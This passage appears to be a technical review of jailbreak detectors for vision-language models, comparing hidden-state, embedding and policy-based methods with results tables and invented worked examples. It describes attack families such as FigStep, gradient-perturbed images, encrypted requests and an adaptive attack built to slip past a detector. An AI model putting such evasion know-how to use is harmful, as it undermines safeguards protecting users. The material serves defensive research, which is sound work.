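In an invented example, three training datasets lie in a two-dimensional space. Harmless instructions centre on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 1 vertically. Harmless photo questions centre on (0, 6) and jailbreaks on (6, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. The dimensions are uncorrelated, so the Mahalanobis distance divides the difference in each coordinate by its standard deviation before combining the results.

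| New prompt | Position | Distance to instructions | Distance to photo questions | Distance to jailbreaks | MCD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a familiar kind | (5, 0) | 2.5 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Unusual harmless prompt | (−6, 4) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 12.6 | −7.6 |
| Jailbreak of an unfamiliar kind | (−8, 0) | 4.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | −10.0 |

With a threshold of 0, MCD flags the familiar jailbreak and passes the unusual harmless prompt. A one-class detector, which is trained on harmless prompts alone and flags whatever looks unusual, would use only the smallest harmless distance in each row (2.5, 5.0 and 4.0). It would rate the unusual harmless prompt, at 5.0, as the most suspicious of the three. A contrastive detector such as MCD avoids this mistake by also measuring the distance to known harmful prompts.

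As the last row shows, a jailbreak that resembles none of the training attacks can score lower than an ordinary question. RCS has a similar problem with multi-turn attacks, which it misses until its training data include a few of them.

K-nearest contrastive detection (KCD) makes no assumption about Gaussian clouds. It scales every compressed state to length 1 and finds the 50th-nearest harmless and the 50th-nearest harmful training prompt:

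$$s_{\text{KCD}}(z) = \|z - z^{\text{harmless}}_{(50)}\| - \|z - z^{\text{harmful}}_{(50)}\|.$$

Using the 50th neighbour rather than the closest keeps a few odd training prompts from deciding the score.

The RCS paper justifies both scores with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Under this lemma, the best test at any permitted FPR flags prompts whose likelihood ratio, $p(x \mid \text{harmful})/p(x \mid \text{harmless})$, exceeds a threshold. The paper's claim that the MCD score rises and falls with this ratio isn't quite right. For Gaussian clouds of equal overall spread, the logarithm of the ratio is half the difference between the *squared* distances. A prompt at distance 2.5 from the harmless cloud and 1 from the harmful cloud has an MCD score of 1.5 and a log-ratio of about 2.6. At distances of 11 and 10, the MCD score is lower, at 1, but the log-ratio is higher, at 10.5.

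The mismatch mainly affects prompts far from every cluster, so it may not matter much in practice. A bigger limitation is that the lemma assumes a known distribution of harmful prompts, so it gives no guarantee for attacks missing from the training data.

### RCS on held-out attacks

RCS trains on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts. The harmless ones are 500 instructions from Alpaca, 282 prompts from OpenAssistant and 218 image questions from MM-Vet. The harmful ones are 300 direct requests from AdvBench, 150 "do anything now" jailbreaks that people had shared online, and 550 prompts from JailbreakV-28K. The JailbreakV-28K prompts are either text jailbreaks written for language models or requests with a related image. RCS does not train on JailbreakV-28K's FigStep attacks.

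| Test prompts | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest (text) | 250 | 200 |
| FigTxt (text) | 300 | 350 |
| VizWiz (questions about photographs) | 450 | – |
| Perturbed images | – | 200 |
| FigStep attacks from JailbreakV-28K | – | 150 |

This is a much better test than one whose harmless prompts all come from MM-Vet. The harmless half includes the harder questions from XSTest and FigTxt, and only JailbreakV-28K appears in both training and testing.

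Only 350 of the 900 harmful prompts are jailbreaks. The other 550 are direct requests in plain text, and RCS was trained on 300 such requests. The overall results therefore measure transfer to new datasets at least as much as transfer to new attacks.

RCS was trained and tested 20 times with different random seeds. The table shows averages in per cent for one of the three selected layers of each VLM, with standard deviations where the paper gives them.

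| Protected model and detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, MCD (layer 16) | 98.6 ± 0.1 | 97.2 ± 1.1 | 15.2 ± 5.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6, KCD (layer 16) | 97.7 ± 0.9 | 94.1 ± 3.6 | 10.1 ± 6.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6, HiddenDetect | 90.1 | 79.9 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MCD (layer 22) | 98.1 ± 0.6 | 98.2 ± 0.8 | 24.2 ± 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, KCD (layer 22) | 96.1 ± 1.8 | 96.3 ± 1.7 | 18.7 ± 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, HiddenDetect | 79.9 | 85.4 | 37.3 |
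| InternVL3, MCD (layer 21) | 96.2 ± 0.6 | 95.2 ± 0.6 | 17.0 ± 2.7 |
| InternVL3, KCD (layer 21) | 92.6 ± 4.1 | 97.5 ± 1.4 | 15.5 ± 4.1 |

Both versions of RCS clearly beat HiddenDetect, though RCS had 2,000 labelled examples and HiddenDetect had twelve. RCS also beat detectors trained on CLIP and FLAVA embeddings.

The FPR varies a lot between runs. MCD on LLaVA flags 15.2% of harmless prompts on average but only 2.8% in its best run. The RCS paper attributes the variation to the compression network, which has about a million parameters but is trained on few prompts. But MCD's AUROC on LLaVA hardly changes between runs, so the network must rank prompts about equally well each time. The variation probably comes from the threshold, which RCS sets on held-out training data and then applies to prompts from different datasets.

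The next table gives the AUROC in per cent with and without the compression. Principal component analysis (PCA), like VLMGuard's scoring step, keeps only the directions of greatest variation.

| Input to the score | LLaVA, KCD | LLaVA, MCD | InternVL3, KCD | InternVL3, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 96.1 | 95.0 | 84.6 | 81.0 |
| PCA, 256 numbers | 95.3 | 96.2 | 87.3 | 83.2 |
| Trained network, 256 numbers | 97.7 | 98.6 | 93.0 | 95.0 |

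The network adds only two to four points over the raw hidden state on LLaVA, but eight to fourteen on InternVL3. It can also make detection worse if one of its training losses is removed. On LLaVA, KCD reaches an AUROC of 96.1% with no network, but 89.2% with a network trained without the dataset loss and 88.0% with one trained without the separation loss.

The choice of token position matters even more. At layer 16 of LLaVA, replacing the last-token hidden state with an average over all tokens lowers the AUROC to 72.7% for KCD and 73.8% for MCD.

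### LoD turns each layer into a probability

In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train LoD without any jailbreak examples, reasoning that a detector can't overfit to attacks that aren't in its training data.

LoD first learns to distinguish harmless prompts from direct harmful ones. The harmless prompts are questions about pictures from the GQA dataset, such as whether a vehicle is tall and large, and the harmful ones are requests from AdvBench. An image generator creates a matching picture for every prompt in both groups, so LoD can't tell the groups apart by whether their images are real photographs. Liang and colleagues use 100 prompts from each group for training and 100 from each for validation.

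They fit one linear classifier per layer. If $e^l$ is the vector of activations at layer $l$, the classifier computes

$$C_l(e^l) = \text{sigmoid}(w_l^\top e^l + b_l),$$

a number between 0 and 1. LoD keeps the layers whose classifier gets more than 90% of prompts right on held-out data, and collects their outputs in one vector

$$S = \big(C_1(e^1),\, C_2(e^2),\, \ldots,\, C_L(e^L)\big).$$

This reduces a prompt from thousands of numbers per layer to one.

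Each number is the classifier's estimate that the prompt belongs with AdvBench rather than GQA. Liang and colleagues describe it as the probability that the VLM considers the prompt unsafe, but the two could differ, because AdvBench requests and GQA questions differ in topic and grammar as well as in harm. The classifiers pass 90% accuracy as early as the fourth layer, against about the tenth in text-only language models. Liang and colleagues suggest that pictures make harm apparent earlier, but early layers could equally be picking up differences in wording and subject matter.

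When Liang and colleagues ran jailbreak prompts through these classifiers, the average probabilities fell between those for harmless and direct harmful prompts at most layers, and stayed clearly above those for harmless prompts. So the attacks weaken the signal but don't remove it, which fits the evidence from HiddenDetect.

An autoencoder then learns what the vectors of harmless prompts look like. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and tries to rebuild it. LoD trains one on 320 harmless prompts, with 80 more for validation, and uses the rebuilding error as its score:

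$$\delta = \|\hat{S} - S\|^2.$$

In an invented model with three layers, a harmless prompt might have the vector (0.1, 0.0, 0.1). The autoencoder was trained on many similar vectors and returns (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), for a squared error of 0.01. A jailbreak prompt might have the vector (0.6, 0.9, 0.5). The autoencoder has learned to produce only low values and returns (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), so the squared error is $0.16 + 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.89$.

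LoD thus combines a classifier that needs harmful examples with a one-class detector that doesn't. The one-class detector flags only inputs with unusual layer probabilities, so an unfamiliar topic should affect it less than if it used the full hidden state.

### LoD's near-perfect scores

Liang and colleagues test LoD on five attacks that were not used to train it. MML encrypts a request across text and image and has the model decode it. JOOD transforms the input into a form unlike the model's training data. VAJM perturbs the image using gradients, and UMK also adds an optimised text prefix. The fifth attack, HADES, uses its own data, while the other four start from the same 400 MM-SafetyBench requests. The harmless prompts are 400 questions from SEED-Bench.

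The table gives the lowest AUROC over the five attacks, followed by the average.

| Protected model | LoD | HiddenDetect | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.9997 / 0.9999 | 0.453 / 0.867 | 0.056 / 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.9999 / 0.9999 | 0.337 / 0.676 | 0.903 / 0.953 |
| CogVLM | 0.9998 / 0.9999 | 0.886 / 0.941 | 0.452 / 0.755 |

HiddenDetect scores lowest on MML for both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, and both scores are below chance. This may be because the request is still encrypted when the model finishes reading it, so nothing resembling a refusal has formed. HiddenDetect may also be at a disadvantage because Liang and colleagues ran it on only layer 24 of Qwen2.5-VL, while the RCS paper used layers 22 to 26.

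An AUROC of 0.9999 means that the scores of the two groups barely overlap. In the published results for LLaVA, the harmless SEED-Bench questions have an average error of 0.0095 and a maximum of 0.238. All prompts from three of the attacks have higher errors, with minimums of 0.245 for HADES, 0.374 for VAJM and 0.443 for MML.

The gap is probably this clean partly because of the harmless data. SEED-Bench questions are short and ask about the contents of an image, like the GQA questions used to train the autoencoder. When MM-Vet v2 questions are used instead of SEED-Bench, LoD's average AUROC falls to between 0.968 and 0.982.

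Liang and colleagues also removed parts of LoD one at a time. These are the ranges of average AUROC over the three VLMs:

| Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full LoD | 0.9999 |
| Autoencoder on raw activations from all layers | 0.151 to 0.483 |
| Autoencoder on HiddenDetect's features | 0.629 to 0.813 |
| Layer probabilities with a fixed limit per layer, no autoencoder | 0.710 to 0.879 |

On raw activations, the autoencoder's AUROC of 0.151 means that it usually reconstructs jailbreaks better than harmless SEED-Bench questions. A detector that flags poorly reconstructed activations as unusual would therefore flag the harmless questions more often than the jailbreaks. The layer classifiers avoid this problem because they learn from labels.

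The evidence for the autoencoder is weaker. The version without it flags a prompt if any layer's probability exceeds the highest value seen among harmless validation prompts. That produces a yes or a no. If the AUROC comes from those answers, the curve has a single corner and its area is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

A version that caught every jailbreak and flagged 24% of harmless prompts would score 0.88, even if the underlying probabilities separated the two groups perfectly. Averaging the layer probabilities into a continuous score would have been a fairer comparison, and might have performed nearly as well as the full method.

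The cut-off for keeping layers matters very little. Average AUROC stays at 0.9993 or higher for every cut-off between 80% and 99% accuracy.

### How JailNeurons finds the numbers that affect refusal

In *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) first demonstrate the overfitting problem. For each layer of four VLMs, they trained a linear SVM to distinguish one attack's prompts from harmless MM-Vet questions. On new prompts from the same two datasets, nearly every SVM was close to 100% accurate. They then tested the SVMs on six datasets, three with attacks and three with harmless prompts. For Janus-Pro, one of the VLMs, every layer's SVM fell below 80% accuracy on at least one dataset.

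This seems to conflict with RCS, which does well with one layer. The training data are a likely explanation, since RCS learns from six datasets with and without images, whereas each of these SVMs learned from two. More varied training prompts may provide some of the benefit that Gan and colleagues get by changing the features.

Their change is to discard most of the hidden state. They call each number in a layer's output a neuron, and look for the neurons that keep the model from refusing a jailbreak. For one layer with output $o$, they learn a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron, and replace the output with

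$$(1-m) \odot o,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A mask value of 1 silences a neuron and 0 leaves it alone. Using prompts that have already jailbroken the model, they adjust the mask to minimise

$$\lambda \|m\|_1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f(m, x), \text{“Sorry”}\big).$$

The first term is small when the mask silences few neurons, and the second is small when the model begins its answer with "Sorry". After 200 steps, the neurons whose mask value exceeds a cut-off $\tau$ are the JailNeurons.

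Suppose a layer outputs four numbers, (2, −1, 3, 0.5), and the learned mask is (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.6). The masked output is (0.2, −1, 2.7, 0.2). With $\tau = 0.4$, the first and fourth neurons are JailNeurons. The mask only selects these neurons, and the detector uses their original values, 2 and 0.5.

JailNeurons selects neurons from evenly spaced layers, every fifth layer for LLaVA-1.5 and every third for Janus-Pro. It joins their values into one vector and trains a linear SVM on jailbreak and harmless prompts. At the default $\lambda$ of 0.1, the selected neurons make up less than 2% of all neurons. For LLaVA, with seven layers of 4,096 values, that leaves fewer than about 570 values per prompt. Evenly spaced layers did better in most settings than the first layers, the last layers, random layers or the layers around layer 20 that HiddenDetect favours.

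### Detection rates and false positives for JailNeurons

The table shows the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 5%, with MM-Vet as the harmless training set. The TPR covers only attack prompts that had succeeded against the protected model, which are the ones that matter most. JAMLLM is an attack that perturbs images using gradients.

| Protected model | Attack used for training | JailbreakV-28K | FigStep | JAMLLM |
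|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | JailbreakV-28K | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | JailbreakV-28K | 99.6% | 100% | 85.3% |
| Janus-Pro | FigStep | 83.8% | 100% | 77.6% |

HiddenDetect catches 33.5%, 55.2% and 34.0% of the three attacks on LLaVA.

The 100% result on FigStep after training on JailbreakV-28K is weak evidence of how well the detector handles unseen attacks, because JailbreakV-28K contains FigStep prompts. Gan and colleagues found that 96% of the JailNeurons for FigStep on LLaVA also appear among those for JailbreakV-28K. JAMLLM is a better test because it is an unseen attack, and the result there on LLaVA is either 94.2% or 52.4%, depending on which attack the detector was trained on.

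The harmless training data matter just as much. The false positive rate (FPR) on LLaVA was measured with JailbreakV-28K as the training attack. ScreenSpots and AndroidControl contain tasks for software agents that operate a screen.

| Harmless training set | MM-Vet | MMBench | Text-only prompts | ScreenSpots | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
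| MMBench | 16.8% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Text-only prompts | 28.5% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% |

Gan and colleagues suspect that detectors learn shortcuts. A detector trained on text-only harmless prompts can treat the presence of an image as a sign of attack, and one trained on MMBench can learn its multiple-choice format. The mask evidently doesn't prevent this. Even the version trained on MM-Vet flags 17% of safe XSTest prompts and 39% of prompts from OR-Bench, another over-refusal test. It also flags ordinary prompts, including a request to list key events of the Second World War.

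The mask does help when the training data are good. Gan and colleagues trained other versions on the same LLaVA layers, JailbreakV-28K and MM-Vet:

| Features for the SVM | TPR on JAMLLM | FPR on text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| JailNeurons | 94.2% | 1.9% |
| All neurons | 87.4% | 44.2% |
| All neurons, with an L2 penalty on the weights | 81.2% | 21.8% |
| PCA | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| Neurons chosen by SNIP, a one-step gradient score | 89.6% | 57.7% |

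The biggest improvement is a drop in false positives on text-only prompts. Both training sets contain images, so nothing in training teaches an SVM with access to every neuron to recognize harmless text without an image. Restricting it to neurons that affect refusal seems to remove much of the irrelevant information.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because they depend on settings that an operator would struggle to choose. On Janus-Pro, a cut-off $\tau$ of 0.2 gives 85.3% detection on JAMLLM and 95.6% accuracy on text-only prompts. At 0.4, the value used for LLaVA, these fall to 61.9% and 84.7%. At 0.1, accuracy on text-only prompts is only 68.2%. Gan and colleagues compared cut-offs by their worst accuracy over all six datasets, including the ones that stand for unseen data, and used the best ones in their main tests. An operator facing a truly new attack would have no data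 from it to make this comparison.

Accuracy also depends on the target word. Replacing "sorry" with "unfortunately" while keeping the cut-off at 0.2 lowers accuracy on text-only prompts from 95.6% to 72.2%.

Silencing experiments suggest that these neurons help jailbreaks succeed. On 500 successful JailbreakV-28K prompts, silencing them in one layer of LLaVA raised the probability of "Sorry" from at most 0.001 to between 0.25 and 0.46. Silencing five times as many random neurons never raised it above 0.005. This evidence is partly circular, because Gan and colleagues had trained the mask to produce "Sorry". Better evidence comes from neurons that they found with JailbreakV-28K but not with JAMLLM. Silencing these raised the probability on JAMLLM prompts to between 0.18 and 0.30, so their effect carries over to an attack that was not used to find them.

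Gan and colleagues also tested the detector against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker perturbs an image so that the model answers, while keeping the JailNeuron values close to those for the original image. The detector still caught 90.3% of these prompts. However, the researchers chose the attack's settings by how far its loss fell, whereas a real attacker would choose them by how many prompts got past the detector.

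### What an operator must supply and refit

The training requirements differ more than the amount of data suggests.

| | RCS | LoD | JailNeurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 1,000 from three datasets | 100 for the classifiers, 320 for the autoencoder | Most of MM-Vet's 218 |
| Harmful prompts | 1,000, direct and jailbreak | 100, direct only | A few hundred successful jailbreaks |
| Access to the protected model | Hidden states | Activations at all layers | Hidden states and, for training, gradients |
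| Refit for a new model | Layer choice, compression network, reference clouds or neighbours, threshold | Layer classifiers, autoencoder, threshold | Masks, SVM |

LoD also needs extra harmless prompts to set its threshold, and Liang and colleagues use about 200 from another benchmark.

None of the fitted parts can be reused on another VLM without refitting. The 500th number in a LLaVA hidden state has no relation to the 500th number in a Qwen state, so a boundary that works for one is meaningless for the other. Refitting RCS and LoD is fairly simple, because the operator can run the same labelled prompts through the new model and repeat the training. Liang and colleagues warn that new safety training, as well as a new architecture, may require refitting.

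An update to the same model could be less disruptive. Gan and colleagues located JailNeurons in the VLM LLaVA-NeXT before and after fine-tuning it on a screen-reading task. In the layers they examined, 80% to 94% of the tuned model's JailNeurons were also JailNeurons in the original. After safety training on FigStep, the number of JailNeurons roughly halved, and most of the remaining ones were in the original set. These comparisons show which neurons matter, but not whether the old SVM would still classify prompts correctly after the update.

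JailNeurons also requires prompts that have jailbroken the specific model it protects to build its masks, and these become scarcer as safety training improves. FigStep succeeded on 91.2% of attempts against LLaVA-1.5 but on only 1% against Qwen2-VL. At a 1% success rate, an operator would need about 30,000 FigStep attempts to collect 300 training examples, and would have to use stronger attacks instead.

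## The case for a separate encoder

Many operators can't see the hidden states of the model they use, so they can't run detectors that read them. A company that builds on GPT-4o-mini sends text and images to OpenAI's servers and gets only text back. Even with an open model, the operator has to refit RCS, LoD or JailNeurons after moving to a new VLM.

Researchers who prefer a separate encoder argue that it avoids these problems. CLIP is public, much smaller than most VLMs, and produces the same vectors for a prompt whichever VLM will answer it. An operator can train one detector, put it in front of several models, including closed ones, and keep it when a provider replaces one of them. The detector can also reject a prompt before the VLM runs. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that many detectors need examples of harmful prompts, whereas practitioners often have only a written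 policy on what the model must not help with.

Because the detector is independent of the protected model, it can't take that model's safety training into account. It will block a prompt that the model would have refused anyway, and it can't identify which attacks work on that model. An operator could also protect a closed model by reading the hidden states of a second, open VLM, as Du and colleagues suggest, but running that VLM takes far more computation than running CLIP.

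### Early checks for tampered images

Two methods from 2024, CIDER and MirrorCheck, use embeddings to check images for signs of tampering. Neither classifies requests as harmful or harmless.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, designed CIDER to detect images that an attacker has optimised to make a VLM comply with a harmful request. They reasoned that the optimisation encodes some of the request's meaning in the pixels, so the image's embedding should move towards the request's embedding.

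One experiment paired 40 harmful requests from HarmBench with five perturbed images and five ordinary photographs. For a given request, the perturbed images almost always had higher cosine similarity to it than the photographs did. But similarity varied a lot from one request to the next, so no single cut-off could separate the two kinds of image.

CIDER gets around this by comparing each image with a cleaned-up copy of itself. A diffusion model removes noise from the image in 350 steps, and CIDER computes a new embedding every 50 steps. It flags the prompt if, at any of these points,

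$$\cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{image}}) - \cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{denoised}}) > \tau.$$

Denoising barely changes what an ordinary photograph shows, so its similarity to the text stays about the same. Denoising a perturbed image removes part of the pattern that carried the request, so the similarity drops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a perturbed image goes from 0.24 to 0.17 and a photograph from 0.18 to 0.17. With a threshold of $\tau = 0.03$, CIDER flags only the perturbed image, even though both end at 0.17.

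Xu and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ so that 95% of clean images would pass. They paired these images with harmful requests, so CIDER is supposed to let a harmful request through if the image is clean. That is acceptable for a tampering check, but an operator would need another method to catch direct harmful prompts.

CIDER uses embeddings from LLaVA-1.5's encoders whichever VLM it protects, so its detection rate is the same for every protected model, including the closed GPT-4V. It caught 79.69% of 800 perturbed pairs. Xu and colleagues compared it with JailGuard, which alters a prompt several times and checks whether the protected model's answers stay consistent. JailGuard's detection rate ranged from 32.25% to 94%, depending on the model. CIDER's detection rate was 93.87% on images from ImgJP, a different optimisation attack.

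CIDER also impairs ordinary use, lowering MM-Vet scores by about 30%. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to CIDER refusing images it wrongly flags as perturbed. The drop is much larger than one would expect from a 95% pass rate, so the threshold probably doesn't transfer from the photographs they used to set it. In their tests, passing the denoised image to the VLM instead of refusing hardly affected ordinary use, but let many more attacks succeed.

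Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, deal with perturbed images that make a VLM describe something that isn't there. Their method asks the protected VLM to describe the image and gives the description to a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion. An image encoder then turns both the original $x_{\text{in}}$ and the generated picture $x_{\text{gen}}$ into embeddings, and the score is their cosine similarity:

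$$S = \cos\big(I(x_{\text{in}}),\, I(x_{\text{gen}})\big).$$

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a market stall so that the VLM describes it as a dog on a beach. The text-to-image model then generates a dog on a beach, and the generated image's embedding is far from that of the original photograph. Without tampering, the VLM would describe a market stall, the text-to-image model would generate a different market stall, and the embeddings would be fairly close.

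MirrorCheck only works if the perturbation doesn't fool the image encoder in the same way it fools the VLM. It can therefore average over several encoders, and a later version also picks the encoders at random and adds a little noise to their weights. Fares and colleagues compare two images, rather than the image and its caption, because models like CLIP represent word order and spatial relations in text poorly.

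The later version classified 93% to 99% of images correctly for the VLMs UniDiffuser, BLIP and BLIP-2, but only 85% for LLaVA and 67% for MiniGPT-4. In the same tests, CIDER reached 85% for MiniGPT-4. Fares and colleagues report that the full procedure takes about 15 seconds per image, and that using fewer generation steps reduces this to 1.2 seconds but makes detection slightly worse.

MirrorCheck works with closed models, but it still depends on the protected model to describe the image. It also has no obvious way to detect FigStep, which succeeds when the VLM reads the image correctly.

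### How JailDAM turns a policy into a detector

JailDAM examines the subject matter of a prompt. Nian and colleagues start from a policy with categories such as privacy violation and hate speech. Before deployment, they ask GPT-4o for about 40 short concepts per category, such as "Personal data", "Tracking pixels" and "Phishing attempts" for privacy. They then embed the concepts with CLIP and store the vectors as a memory of unsafe concepts.

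Harmless prompts also mention many of these concepts. The list for hate speech contains "Racial slurs", but also "Online forums" and "Hate crime legislation". A student's question about hate crime law would be close to several concepts on that list.

For a new prompt, CLIP embeds the text and the image separately. JailDAM compares each embedding $E(S)$ with the memory $P$, which has one row per concept:

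$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{E(S)\,P^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding. The softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, so $Z$ shows how the prompt's similarity is spread over the concepts. JailDAM joins the weights for the text and the image into one vector.

As in LoD, an autoencoder then learns to rebuild these vectors for harmless prompts, and the rebuilding error is the score.

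In an invented example, the memory holds three concepts. A question about plums has scaled similarities of (0.2, 0.1, 0), which the softmax turns into weights of about (0.37, 0.33, 0.30). A request for help with phishing has similarities of (2, 0, 0) and weights of about (0.79, 0.11, 0.11). The autoencoder was trained mostly on even weights, so we assume it returns (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) for both. The mean squared error is below 0.001 for the plum question and about 0.095 for the phishing request.

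JailDAM is a one-class detector. GPT-4o's concepts give it some information about harm, but a harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject can also produce an unusual pattern of weights. According to *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, JailDAM tends to confuse unfamiliar harmless prompts with harmful ones.

### JailDAM updates its memory during use

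No policy anticipates every attack, so JailDAM replaces concepts as new prompts arrive. If a prompt's largest weight exceeds a threshold, JailDAM treats the prompt as probably harmful and updates the memory. (This is the rule in the method's equations. The paper's overview diagram gives nearly the opposite rule, an update when similarity to the memory is low.)

To find out what is new about the prompt, JailDAM takes the $K$ closest concepts and subtracts their weighted average from the prompt's embedding:

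$$R = S - \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i P_i,$$

where the weights $w_i$ are larger for closer concepts and add up to 1. The remainder $R$ then replaces the concept with the lowest usage count. For example, if the embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and the only concept used is (1, 0), the remainder is (−0.2, 0.6). The new entry points mostly in the direction that the old concept didn't cover.

Nobody checks whether the prompt that triggered an update was harmful. If it was harmless, part of its content enters the memory of unsafe concepts. This would have been a minor problem in the experiments by Nian and colleagues, because 528 of the 746 test prompts (71%) were jailbreaks. In real traffic nearly all prompts are harmless, so a much larger share of the updates would come from harmless prompts. Each update also changes the weights that later prompts receive, but the autoencoder does not change.

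### JailDAM's results

Nian and colleagues used MM-Vet for the harmless prompts throughout. The table gives the AUROC for JailDAM and the main hidden-state and gradient methods.

| Detector | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailbreakV-28K | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.947 | 0.955 |
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.827 | 0.577 | 0.833 | 0.805 |
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA-1.6 13B | 0.830 | 0.862 | 0.863 | 0.843 |
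| GradSafe, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.908 | 0.851 |

JailDAM clearly performs best, but its margin over HiddenDetect is hard to trust. On MM-SafetyBench with LLaVA, Nian and colleagues report a score of 0.827 for HiddenDetect, whereas Jiang and colleagues report 0.997 on what looks like nearly the same test. Differences in the selected prompts or the implementation could explain the gap, and either would affect the comparison with JailDAM.

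JailDAM also has an advantage on the harmless prompts. The RCS paper reports that JailDAM was trained on 414 questions from MM-Vet v2, a successor to MM-Vet, so the harmless prompts in training and testing were probably very similar.

Updating the memory seems to help, but the published scores for the full method are inconsistent. In the ablation, updating raises AUROC from 0.904 to 0.947 on MM-SafetyBench, from 0.838 to 0.945 on FigStep and from 0.853 to 0.873 on JailbreakV-28K. The ablation's scores for the full method match the main results only on MM-SafetyBench. On JailbreakV-28K, the main result is 0.073 higher than the ablation's, a larger difference than the 0.021 gain from updating.

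AUROC rises sharply as the number of concepts per category increases from 5 to 15, changes little up to 40, and falls slightly by 100.

Nian and colleagues also tested JailDAM on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model. When the detector flags a prompt, a version called JailDAM-D adds a warning not to answer. The share of harmful prompts refused rose from 48.2% to 98.4% on MM-SafetyBench, from 64.0% to 96.7% on FigStep, and from 83.3% to 100% on JailbreakV-28K. Precision was about 99%, so few refusals were needless.

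This is good evidence that a detector can help without access to the model. But the result depends partly on whether the model refuses when warned, and CogVLM's refusal rate on JailbreakV-28K was only 75%. Blocking flagged prompts outright would avoid this problem.

### VLMShield's classifier and training data

VLMShield, which Qi and colleagues published in April 2026, uses CLIP embeddings directly and trains on both harmful and harmless prompts. It puts CLIP's text summary (averaged over several pieces if the text is long) and its image summary, each with 768 numbers, end to end:

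$$E_{\text{joint}} = E_{\text{text}} \oplus E_{\text{image}} \in \mathbb{R}^{1536}.$$

A small neural network reduces these 1,536 numbers to 1,024, then to 512, and then to two, one for harmless and one for harmful. A softmax turns the last two into probabilities. The network has about 2.1 million weights, so training it takes little data or computation compared with training a VLM.

Qi and colleagues list 44,400 prompts from three collections.

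| Source | Type | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4V-Caption | Harmless | 16,000 |
| CC3M | Harmless | 6,000 |
| JailbreakV-28K, text-based attacks | Harmful | 16,000 |
| JailbreakV-28K, image-based attacks | Harmful | 6,400 |

The paper describes the 44,400 prompts as the total before setting aside 20% for testing. However, 16,000 and 6,400 are exactly 80% of the 20,000 text-based and 8,000 image-based prompts in JailbreakV-28K, so the 44,400 may be the training set alone.

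All the harmful examples come from one collection, and the harmless ones come from collections of captioned images. The classifier could therefore have learned differences in style rather than in intent, and good results on held-out prompts from the same collections can't rule this out.

Qi and colleagues give a reason to expect more from CLIP. They examined which tokens CLIP attends to and found that its summary tokens, [EOS] and [CLS], gather information from the most meaningful parts of the input. For the question "Which room is bigger, the double garage or the living room?", [EOS] ends up attending mainly to "bigger", "garage" and "living room". In both MM-Vet and JailbreakV-28K, [EOS] and [CLS] were the main aggregating tokens in every case. This supports the claim that they summarise a prompt well, but it doesn't explain why the summaries would separate harmful prompts from harmless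 ones, because the result is the same for both.

### The classifier has to relate the image to the text

CLIP's image and text encoders don't exchange information, so each of VLMShield's vectors describes only the image or only the text. Joining the vectors adds no information about how the image and text relate, so the classifier has to infer that relationship.

Whether a prompt is harmful can depend on the combination of its text and image. For example, the questions "How do I kill these?" and "How do I breed more of these?" can each be paired with a picture of puppies or anthrax bacteria. Killing puppies and breeding anthrax are harmful, while breeding puppies and killing anthrax are not. Each question and each picture therefore appears in one harmful prompt and one harmless prompt.

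A linear classifier on the joined vector can't get all four right. Its score is a number for the text plus a number for the image,

$$s = a(\text{text}) + b(\text{image}).$$

The two harmful prompts have the same total score as the two harmless prompts, because each pair uses both texts and both images once. No threshold can therefore separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

VLMShield's network is nonlinear because its hidden layers set negative values to zero. This lets it represent combinations like these, but it has to learn them from the training data. Most of the harmful examples are text-based attacks, where the harmful request is already in the text. The classifier can do well on these without relating the text to the image, so training does little to teach it to relate them.

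Qi and colleagues argue that joining the vectors works because CLIP has already placed text and images in a shared space. Cosine similarity is the normal measure of how a text and an image relate in that space. CIDER computes it directly, whereas VLMShield's network would have to approximate it from 1,536 separate numbers, a problem that a VLM's last-token state doesn't have. Adding the similarity as an extra input might improve VLMShield and would be easy to test.

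### VLMShield's miss rates

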